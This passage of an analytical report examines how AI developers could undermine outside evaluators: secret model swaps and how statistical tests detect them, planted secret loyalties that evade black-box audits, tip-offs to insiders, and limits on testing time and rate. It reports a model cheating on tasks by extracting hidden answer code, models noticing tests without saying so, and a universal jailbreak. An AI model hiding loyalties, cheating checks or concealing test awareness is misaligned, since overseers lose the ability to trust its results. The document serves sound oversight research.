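Separating the models made little difference here. Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 either way, and two percentage points on 152 tasks is about three tasks. The 17.6 per cent also isn't a clean measure of Opus 4.8's performance, because the diverted tasks may have been harder than the rest and Fable 5 had done part of the work on some of them.

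The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If the safeguards had diverted 35 per cent of tasks, the weighted average of the two pass rates would be 21.0 per cent (0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6), so the evaluators may have counted diverted tasks in more than one way. They could make the comparison only because Anthropic logged each switch. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* shows that Artificial Analysis later labelled its Fable 5 score "with fallback", so readers can see that the score describes two models.

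### The safeguard that Anthropic first hid

Anthropic originally planned to hide Fable 5's safeguards on requests about building frontier AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the system card, which said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal signals to steer its behaviour (steering vectors), or add a small set of extra trained weights. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

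An outside researcher testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI development would have sent these same requests. The researcher would have recorded poor answers and concluded that the model was weak, when Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. Anthropic had disclosed that it might do this, but nobody could have told when it was happening.

The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible too (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

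There was a real argument for hiding the switch. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a visible switch lets an attacker learn which prompts trigger the classifier, and so how to avoid it. The developer then has to block a much wider range of requests, which catches more innocent users. Mowshowitz still thinks hiding the switch was worse, because people who can't tell when it happens will suspect it whenever an answer looks odd. This is a bigger problem for evaluators than for most customers. A customer can judge whether code works, but an evaluator who gets a bad answer needs to know whether the model couldn't do better or the developer wouldn't let it.

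Outsiders learned of the hidden safeguard because Anthropic described it on one of 319 pages. They hadn't found it by testing.

### How to compare two endpoints

Statistics can help an outsider who has no such document. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who rent open-weight models from cloud companies. These companies may quietly quantise a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save money, or change it in other ways. Comparing single answers can't reveal this, because the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues compare two collections of answers instead:

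1. The auditor picks some prompts. Most of the experiments used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects 250 answers, about ten per prompt, from a trusted copy of the model, and 250 from the API, with the same settings. Call the two sources P and Q.
3. For every two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the share of positions at which both have the same token. Call this share k.
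4. The auditor calculates the distance between the sources, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

   MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

5. The auditor shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates the distance, many times over. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

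Suppose one prompt gets two four-word answers from each source. P gives "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", and Q gives "the dog ran off" and "the dog ran home". The two answers from P match at three of four positions, and so do the two from Q, so the average match within each source is 0.75. Answers from P and Q share only "the", so the average match across sources is 0.25. The distance is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1. If both sources were the same model, answers would match across sources as often as within them, and the distance would be near zero.

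Four answers are too few to prove anything. They can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so even this large distance would occur by chance one time in three.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantised or watermarked models a median of 77.4 per cent of the time, though it detected the mildest quantisation much less often. It detected most swaps to an entirely different model every time, and swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family about three times in four. It also detected light retraining more than half the time, even when the new training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

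Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the trusted copy. Eleven endpoints failed, when fewer than one should have failed by chance. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity served a Llama model whose answers were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

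The test detects a difference but not its cause, so a failing endpoint may have been running a compressed model or had a faulty setting. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Why the test needs a trusted copy

The audit worked because Meta had published the weights, which gave Gao and colleagues a copy that no API provider controlled. A closed developer holds the only copies of its model, so if an evaluator asks it for reference answers, the company under suspicion supplies both those answers and the ones being checked against them.

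Newer methods still need a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a reference model, then checks whether the API's answers rank high among the reference answers as often as they rank low, as they should if the models are the same. The auditor has to run the reference model locally because the test needs the probabilities that model gives to each token. *DiFR* proposes using a shared random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, but this also requires a trusted copy to recompute the answers.

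Without a trusted copy of the model, an evaluator could still save the API's answers from before release and compare them with the public version's later, or send the same prompts from its own account and from an ordinary one. A difference would show that something had changed, but routine updates cause differences too. No secret swap was involved when Fable 5 returned from its withdrawal under the same name with added safeguards, yet Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported that the model's pass rate on one set of debugging tasks had dropped from 69.7 to 50.3 per cent.

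A careful developer could also keep the difference small. Suppose it sends a random share s of an evaluator's requests to a weaker model R and the rest to the real model P. Because MMD is a squared distance, the result is:

MMD(P, Q) = s² × MMD(P, R)

If s, the share of answers swapped, is one-tenth, the distance is a hundredth of what a complete swap would produce, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the swap. The swap would also distort the evaluation less, since nine answers in ten would be genuine.

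A developer that swaps only on certain subjects could do more damage with less risk of being caught. A test using Wikipedia passages about film history would not have triggered Fable 5's biology classifier, so it would have found nothing unusual. In an audit by Gao and colleagues, one provider's Llama 3.1 8B similarly passed on Wikipedia prompts but failed on coding and instruction prompts. An auditor therefore has to test with the prompts it cares about, which for a safety evaluator are the ones it most wants to keep secret.

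### Testing through ordinary accounts

An evaluator can also sign up like anyone else, under a name the developer doesn't recognise. The developer then can't look it up on a list, so any special treatment would have to depend on the prompts themselves. Even a small test of this kind is a useful check on a larger official one. If a model passes 50 per cent of questions through the evaluator's named account and 40 per cent through the unrecognised one, about 400 questions on each would give the evaluator an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

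An unnamed account hides the evaluator's name, but the developer still receives the text, the payment details and the network address. As Greyball showed, a company that wants to can often work out who someone is from such details. The model itself may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, and the model didn't always say so when it noticed.

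An evaluator can test anonymously through an ordinary account only after the model is released, which is too late to influence the decision to release it. The evaluator also gets the public version with its safeguards on, so it can test how the product behaves but not how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Mythos 5 is no exception, because its approved users aren't anonymous.

Developers' rules further limit evaluators' ability to test anonymously. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from bypassing its protective measures, which covers much of red-teaming, and a developer can suspend an account that repeatedly triggers its classifiers. Since 2025 OpenAI has also required organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models through the API. An evaluator could ask someone with no known link to it to open the account, but that person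 might be breaking the terms and would bear the consequences.

### Legal protection for testers

American law already gives such testers some cover against prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers could create fake profiles on job sites, against the sites' terms, without committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The researchers planned to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under that law over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as the search for security flaws, so it would not clearly protect someone testing whether a model favours its maker. Neither the ruling nor the policy stops a developer from closing a tester's account or suing for breach of contract.

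*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a way to fill that gap. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, or that developers could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

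If researchers have to register their accounts with the developer in advance to get the protection, they lose their anonymity. A university could instead keep the register and confirm a researcher's status only after the developer had suspended the account. The developer would still learn who the tester was, but the tester would already have some answers that the developer had given to what looked like an ordinary customer.

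## What could company leaders do if they learn what is being tested?

Some tests concern the people who run a company as well as its model. An evaluator might check whether insiders have trained a model to serve them secretly, or whether they use it internally in ways they haven't disclosed. A tip-off would let those people act before the evaluator has a result. Tip-offs are a crime in some other fields. In the United States, someone who warns an employer of a workplace safety inspection without permission can go to prison for up to six months. In Britain, a bank employee who lets a customer know that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering can go to prison for up to two years.

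### Hidden loyalties

People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI systems could replace many of those helpers. It also warns about systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few insiders having sole use of powerful capabilities.

Kwon and colleagues define the hidden kind more precisely in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and hasn't disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company.

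There is no public evidence that an executive has done this. The nearest case in Kwon and colleagues' summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, involves xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. That is plausible, so an evaluator who catches a model favouring its maker's owner still has to find out whether anyone planned it.

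The case for suspecting company leaders rests on their opportunity to act, which doesn't show that any of them wants to. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and states. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems, use versions of the model without safeguards, and bypass security and monitoring.

Whether a test can find a loyalty depends on what triggers that loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* distinguishes loyalties that a password switches on from loyalties the model always pursues. A password of eight random letters has about 209 billion possible values, so no evaluator will find it by guessing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a trigger that needs two signals at once, such as American-looking code and the name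 of a particular company, so that it stays dormant while the developer tests the model. Evaluators are more likely to find a loyalty triggered by recognisable situations, because they can create those situations in tests.

Even then, it helps auditors a great deal to suspect a particular person of being the one the model secretly serves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician, but only with users whose extreme views already favoured that politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that were not.

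Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five fixed techniques, such as asking about the loyalty directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. They made 30 attempts per technique on each model and varied how much the auditor knew. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew what kind of situation triggered it. When auditors also knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts (five of 30) against one model, and many techniques still found nothing.

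The models were small, and Lamerton and Roger had deliberately planted a narrow loyalty in them. But the knowledge that helped was the suspect's name, and an evaluator who uses the name has to put it in prompts that the developer can read.

### A search for triggers, as the developer sees it

Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, counting senior officials in several countries and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000. Suppose an evaluator starts with the 25 high-priority principals and adds four comparable people for each as controls. It writes 12 situations, including one in which the model must advise a board member who is thinking of reporting the named person to a regulator. Running every name through every situation five times takes 7,500 requests (125 × 12 × 5), or 60 per name.

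Suppose also that the model sides with the named person 6 per cent of the time for ordinary names and 18 per cent of the time for its secret principal. In one of their checks, Lamerton and Roger found rates of 18 per cent for the real principal and 4 to 8 per cent for four substitutes. Their auditors already knew the name and the trigger, so the assumption is generous. The evaluator will look again at any suspect whom the model favours in at least eight of the 60 answers.

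This rule would flag the real principal more than eight times in ten. It would also flag any given innocent person 2.6 per cent of the time, so with 24 innocent people on the list there is nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm. The evaluator therefore can't publish after the first sweep, which has flagged one person, the developer's head of research. The next day it sends another 1,000 requests about that person and their four controls.

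The first sweep needn't have alarmed anyone. If the evaluator sends the same 125 names to every developer, the head of research is on the list because of the job. Using one list everywhere also makes the results easier to read, because Banerjee expects loyalties to differ between companies, so a person whom only one company's model favours would stand out. The second day is what gives the suspicion away. Someone at the developer who reads the log could now learn:

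- which colleagues are on the list, and which of them the evaluator has gone back to;
- which situations the evaluator has tried, and so which it hasn't thought of;
- how the model answered, which lets the developer score the test before the evaluator has finished;
- possibly, that somebody has talked. If a prompt mentions an unannounced project or a private meeting, an insider probably supplied it.

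Zero data retention would help more here than in the invented biology test, where token counts and labels revealed the subject. The sensitive fact here is a name, which the metadata doesn't include. An analyst could still see 12 groups of near-identical requests, followed by a burst the next day, and guess that the evaluator was comparing people or products.

An evaluator can't find undisclosed internal use of a model by sending it prompts. It needs records of who used which version and how much computing power they took. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends compute accounting, the systematic tracking of computing power, partly to reveal training runs or uses that a company hasn't disclosed. But the evaluator has to ask the company for these records, and its request reveals what it is investigating. If it asks for records of the executive team's use of the unrestricted model in March, the company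 learns which people, system and month are in question while it still holds the records.

### What a warned insider could do

A guilty insider with enough authority would have several options, and a company with nothing to hide might do any of the same things.

| Response | Use to a guilty insider | Innocent reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the version | The evaluator can't finish or repeat the test | A fault, or a planned replacement |
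| Retrain it | The behaviour goes away or becomes harder to find | Routine improvement |
| Narrow the scope | Questions about staff are off limits | Privacy, or the cost in staff time |
| End the contract | The test stops | A dispute over money or terms |
| Prepare an explanation | The company's account comes out first | The behaviour really was an accident |
| Look for the employee who raised the concern | The source falls silent, and others take note | A real leak of trade secrets |

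There is no public record of a developer doing any of these things because of what it read in an evaluator's log. The right-hand column shows one reason such a case would be hard to prove.

Retraining could make a loyalty harder to find in later searches too. To make their models' loyalty selective, Lamerton and Roger trained them on near misses, conversations that resembled the trigger but in which the model should behave normally. A model trained without near misses showed the loyalty in 22 per cent of conversations without the trigger, compared with 1.5 per cent for a model of the same size trained with them. An evaluator's unsuccessful prompts are also near misses. An insider who had the log could train the model to behave normally on all of them, which would probably make the loyalty narrower and the next search harder. This is an inference from the experiment, as nobody appears to have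 tried it.

Leaders could also refuse access, which is cruder, and evaluators can penalize them for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors hold an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditing standards already allow. This works only if the evaluator can tell the public that the developer refused.

Company leaders have tried to identify sources before. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior colleague he had recruited. They failed, and British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted in December 2022 that employees had looked at journalists' data in the app, including IP addresses, to see whether they had been near staff suspected of leaking. ByteDance had this data only because the journalists used its app, and an AI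 developer gets the same kind of data from an evaluator's account.

### Can leaders get the logs?

The clearest published controls are Anthropic's rules for text it stores under its 30-day policy. An executive who wanted to read an evaluator's prompts would have to go through an approved reviewer, and the access would be logged. But Anthropic wrote these rules to reassure customers about ordinary staff. The rules don't specify who appoints the reviewers, who they report to, or whether they may summarise what they read for the chief executive. The access log would help an evaluator only if it were read by someone the executive doesn't control.

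Leaders may not need the log to learn what is being tested. The employee who arranges an evaluator's account and answers its technical questions will usually know what the test is about, so an executive could find out by asking how it is going. When a classifier flags an evaluator's requests, staff may also, rightly, report it to their superiors as a security matter.

Companies have also read customers' messages when their own interests were at stake. In 2012 Microsoft searched the Hotmail account of a blogger who had received stolen Windows code, to find out which employee had leaked it. Its terms of service allowed the search, and its lawyers approved it. Internal approval did not prevent the search because the lawyers worked for the company whose secrets had leaked. The search became public in 2014, and after criticism Microsoft promised to pass such cases to the police.

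Financial auditing has a partial answer to this. At American listed companies, a board committee, not management, hires the outside auditor and must give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously. An AI developer could send every request for an evaluator's logs to such a committee and give the evaluator a copy of the access record. Kwon and colleagues recommend something similar for training systems, which they call "zero-trust governance". The system checks every access request, whoever makes it, and they say this should apply to executives too. A committee would offer weaker protection if the chief executive also controls the board. An embedded evaluator could watch the access record from inside, though only with the company's consent.

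### How much notice do inspectors give elsewhere?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries' nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Under its standard agreement, it must give a week's notice of most routine inspections, but only 24 hours' notice for plants and stores that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. It may also carry out some routine inspections, chosen by random sampling, without notice.

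Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which the agency adopted in 1997. It lets inspectors visit further locations with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site for another inspection can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The notice must be in writing and give the reason for the visit, so the country learns the purpose, but only shortly beforehand.

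The IAEA's rules prevent some accidental tip-offs that AI evaluators still risk. A random visit doesn't imply that inspectors suspect anyone, just as sending the same 125 names to every developer doesn't single one out. The Protocol also requires countries to give inspectors visas that last at least a year, because applying before each trip would warn the country that they were coming. An evaluator who has to ask the developer for a new account, higher limits or lifted safeguards before each test warns the developer each time.

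Inspectors can sometimes find evidence even after a delay. In 2003 the IAEA asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed for months and substantially rebuilt the premises in the meantime, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Physical traces are hard to remove from a building, whereas an AI developer can remove evidence far more thoroughly by deleting a record or replacing a model version.

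Researchers have measured the effect of advance notice mostly in health care, with mixed results. Toffolutti, McKee and Stuckler (2017) studied 205 hospitals in England's National Health Service and wrote in their title that the evidence "points to 'gaming'". In the two months around an inspection, the share of patients who called their hospital's cleanliness excellent was 2.5 to 11 percentage points higher than at other times. The rise was concentrated in hospitals that outsourced cleaning. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites this study as a lesson for AI audits, and also reports research in which unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care.

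By contrast, a randomised trial in Denmark found that surprise hospital inspections did not reveal significantly more problems than announced ones. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers and colleagues (2017) assigned 12 hospitals to surprise visits and 11 to announced ones, and had the same group of nine inspectors check 113 indicators. The failure rates differed by less than one percentage point. All the hospitals had volunteered for the trial, so even those in the surprise group presumably knew that inspectors would come.

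The studies are compatible if notice mainly helps people hide things they can change quickly. A hospital can clean its wards in a week, but it can't rewrite all its procedures and retrain its staff in that time. An AI developer can block a known list of prompts or delete a file within hours, and a tip-off would do the most harm in those cases. Training a loyalty out of a large model takes longer, and the attempt would leave records unless the insider could delete those too.

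### Why evaluators often give notice anyway

Most evaluators don't suspect anyone of wrongdoing. A team measuring whether a model can write computer viruses wants the developer's help, and the developer's leaders would usually like to know the answer. If all evaluators treated the company as a suspect, they would lose that help and learn nothing more.

Advance notice also gives developers time to arrange what evaluators need. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which weighs unannounced reviews of developers, lists what a company may need time to arrange, including vetting, managed devices, supervision, interviews and access to systems. A visit at short notice might even require pausing a large training run. These burdens would make developers less willing to accept unannounced reviews voluntarily, and surprise adds little where the evidence is hard to manipulate. The research on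 nursing homes similarly suggests that announced inspections could be better at finding organisational problems, which inspectors may understand only by talking to managers and reading documents.

An insider clever enough to plant a loyalty would expect someone to look for it. The models that Lamerton and Roger built passed most audits even though no one had warned the models or their makers that an audit was coming. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that tests that last a few weeks and rely on an API cannot detect "any intentional concealment". It reserves regular unannounced inspections for the highest of its four levels of assurance, which it says might be feasible by late 2027 with heavy investment and could cost several million dollars a year.

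This is a good argument against expecting much from secrecy alone. But a tip-off can still do harm, because hiding everything in advance is much harder than hiding the one thing an evaluator has started to ask about. Unless the log reveals the evaluator's questions, the insider has to guess all of them beforehand.

A warning may make the public safer if the head of research in the example learns of the test and quietly has the loyal model withdrawn. But an insider who has only been warned keeps the same job and access, and now knows more about how evaluators search. Banerjee writes that the aim is to deter people from planting loyalties, which requires that they expect to be caught.

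Fairness to the suspect is another reason to give notice at some point. In the worked example, the first sweep had a nearly even chance of flagging an innocent person, and a rumour that someone had secretly taken control of an AI model could end their career. The suspect should have a chance to respond before the evaluator publishes.

In cartel cases, the European Commission handles this conflict by collecting evidence before it asks the company to respond. Its officials arrive at the company's offices without warning and copy documents, sealing rooms overnight if they need to. The company later receives the charges in writing, sees the file and can demand a hearing. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million because someone had broken a seal. AI evaluators work by agreement and can't seal rooms. But before anyone is under suspicion, they could ask for a contract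 that requires the developer to preserve its training data records, past model versions and internal usage logs, and to lodge hashes of them with a third party. A warned insider could still delete a file, but the hashes would show that it had existed, and its absence would be evidence.

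## Who controls the dates, the speed, the model version and the report?

A developer can change what an evaluator finds without reading its queries. It decides when access opens and closes, how fast the evaluator can send requests, which version of the model to offer and whether its safeguards are on. It also chooses what to tell the evaluator about the model, and the contract may give it final say over the report. Evaluators usually know about these decisions, unlike a secret swap of models, but can rarely overrule them.

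### How long evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups faced the short deadlines, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4's testers had six months in 2023, while testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week. The word "reckless" came from a current tester. In response to the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

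The testing times that companies and evaluators have published since then are mostly short, but they haven't shrunk steadily. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists them up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so individual dates could be wrong.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
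| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, by OpenAI's count |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
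| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biology tests) | 8 days |

Some of these entries count days of access and others count days of work. Many models are missing because nobody published a duration for them.

GPT-5 had the longest window of the recent models. METR received its first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That is 20 working days from first access to release, matching the EU Code's guideline and far more than any other model in the table had. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that the extra access, along with better methods, had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

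Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. Anthropic reported Apollo's decision in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. An evaluator that ran its old tests instead and found nothing would have reassured readers more, but with weaker evidence than new experiments could provide.

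Companies have practical reasons for short testing windows. They finish models late, rivals are about to release their own, and staff have to supervise the evaluators. New versions also come out often. OpenAI released at least five, including GPT-5.5, in the 38 weeks between GPT-5 and the end of April 2026. Testing each for twenty working days would have taken 20 of those weeks, and METR and UK AISI test other companies' models too. A full window makes most sense for a model that is much more capable than the last one. But the developer usually decides which models those are, and it may not know until someone has tested them.

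A staged release can give evaluators more time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 but, at the US government's request, first offered it only to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI later described the testing before general release as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". But partners who want to use a product aren't a substitute for evaluators who choose their own tests. METR published its report on the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the day the preview began.

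### What a rate limit does to a ten-day window

The rate limit determines how much testing an evaluator can fit in the testing window. For example, running an agent on 180 tasks, with eight attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt, would take 2.88 billion tokens.

Two million tokens is not much for an agent, because the model processes its whole history again at every step. After 50 steps that each add 1,600 tokens, the history is only 80,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,600 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.04 million.

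The full run needs:

180 × 8 × 2,000,000 = 2.88 billion tokens

A test that uses 2.88 billion tokens takes 24 hours at a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, and ten days at 200,000 tokens a minute.

With the higher limit, an evaluator that has ten days of access can finish the run on the second day, find that a faulty script spoiled a third of the tasks, fix it and run everything again. With the lower limit, a single run takes all ten days even if requests fill the limit every minute, day and night, which leaves no time to try out prompts or repeat failed tasks.

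An evaluator might realistically set aside three days to get the agent working and two to review what the agent did. In the remaining five days, the lower limit allows 1.44 billion tokens, half of what the evaluator wanted. The evaluator can drop half the tasks, halve the tokens for each attempt, or cut the attempts at each task to four.

Fewer attempts per task make the average success rate less precise but don't bias it. They also reduce the number of tasks the model solves at least once. If a model succeeds on a task one time in ten, eight attempts will produce at least one success 57 per cent of the time, and four attempts only 34 per cent. A single success is often what matters for dangerous abilities, because a criminal can keep trying until something works.

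The number of attempts a model is allowed can change its score substantially. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 per cent on expert-level cyber tasks with one attempt and 90.5 per cent with five, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). If the model had the same two-in-three chance on every task, it would have solved 99.6 per cent of them with five attempts. Its actual five-attempt score was lower, which suggests that it solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so extra attempts help most with the tasks in between.

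GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. If the model's true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator with time for only three attempts would see no success 73 per cent of the time, and one with time for ten would see none 35 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, an evaluator who sees three straight failures can't rule out a success rate as high as 63 per cent. After ten straight failures, the evaluator still can't rule out 26 per cent.

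Cutting the tokens for each attempt also lowers scores, and GPT-5.5's scores were still rising at UK AISI's limits of 50 million tokens on the narrower tasks and 100 million on the simulated networks. Ten attempts at a single simulated network, at 100 million tokens each, use up to a billion tokens, which takes about three and a half days at 200,000 a minute. OpenAI advises evaluators to call a result a lower bound when performance is still rising. This is good advice, but people who repeat the score may leave out the qualification.

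The way a developer counts tokens can matter as much as the limit. Some developers don't count cached text. In the example, only the 80,000 tokens of new text in each attempt would then count, so the whole run would total 115.2 million tokens and fit into less than ten hours at the lower limit. An attempt still can't go faster than the model answers, because its steps run one after another. An access agreement should therefore specify the dates, the number of tokens and how the developer will count them.

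A developer may set a low limit only because it is short of processors for a new model. Evaluators also limit their own tests because of cost. ARC Prize spends at most $10,000 on an evaluation run and uses a single run. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the 2.88 billion tokens would cost $14,400. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but uses access and tokens that companies provide. Free tokens let evaluators afford larger tests, but the developer decides how many tokens to provide and so limits the size of the test.

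The service can also fail. ARC Prize sometimes can't complete a test because requests keep timing out despite retries, which happens more often at a model's higher reasoning settings. Its policy is to state which setting it left out and why. Otherwise, readers might assume the best published score is the best the model can do.

### Which version the evaluator gets

Developers save many checkpoints while they train a model and can offer evaluators any of them, or a variant that refuses fewer requests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another with reduced refusals. In one set of cyber tests, CAISI's experts used the launch version and switched to the other when the launch version refused.

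An evaluator with only the launch version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The variant with reduced refusals better shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them. A developer that offers only one of the two therefore decides which of these questions the evaluator can answer.

Testing an early checkpoint raises a different problem, because the developer may keep improving the model afterwards. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to rerun its tests on the released version and report any differences.

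Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer testing window can make the mismatch between the tested and released versions worse, because the model may change a lot during the 20 working days before release. A developer could freeze the model and wait for the results, but that would delay the release by a month. This is probably why evaluators often have to choose between an early version and a short test.

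Scores published under the same model name may describe different versions. When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it scores the older models' latest versions and warns that the results may differ from those it published at launch. So an outside score for GPT-5.4 from before its release and a later one from OpenAI may describe slightly different models.

### A release with an unfinished test

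OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 before an outside test was complete. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because of a configuration problem in the version it was given. OpenAI published the system card on 23 April 2026 with the check still undone.

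OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns run by outside red-teamers. The final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak verified in those campaigns. But safeguards that block known jailbreaks can still fail against new ones, and the team that had broken the earlier version in six hours never got a working copy of the final version.

Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the safeguards might well be sound and that OpenAI's monitoring of users added some protection. But he objected that OpenAI makes the final decision and has no duty to wait for evaluators or listen to them.

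The configuration problem looks like an accident, and the public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it. But because OpenAI set the release date, UK AISI lost its final test, while OpenAI apparently wasn't delayed. If the agreement had tied the release to a completed check, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

### What the developer tells the evaluator

Background information can change a conclusion when a test gives an unclear result, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol did. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

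The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data on several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most. METR (2026) didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It thinks prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. An evaluator could therefore rewrite its instructions and rerun the tasks, but that would take more time and tokens.

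METR relied instead on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI. These led it to believe that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, and it concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research. That seems reasonable, but it rests partly on scores that METR didn't produce and that OpenAI chose to share. There is no sign that OpenAI held back better scores, but METR would have had little chance of noticing through an API if it had.

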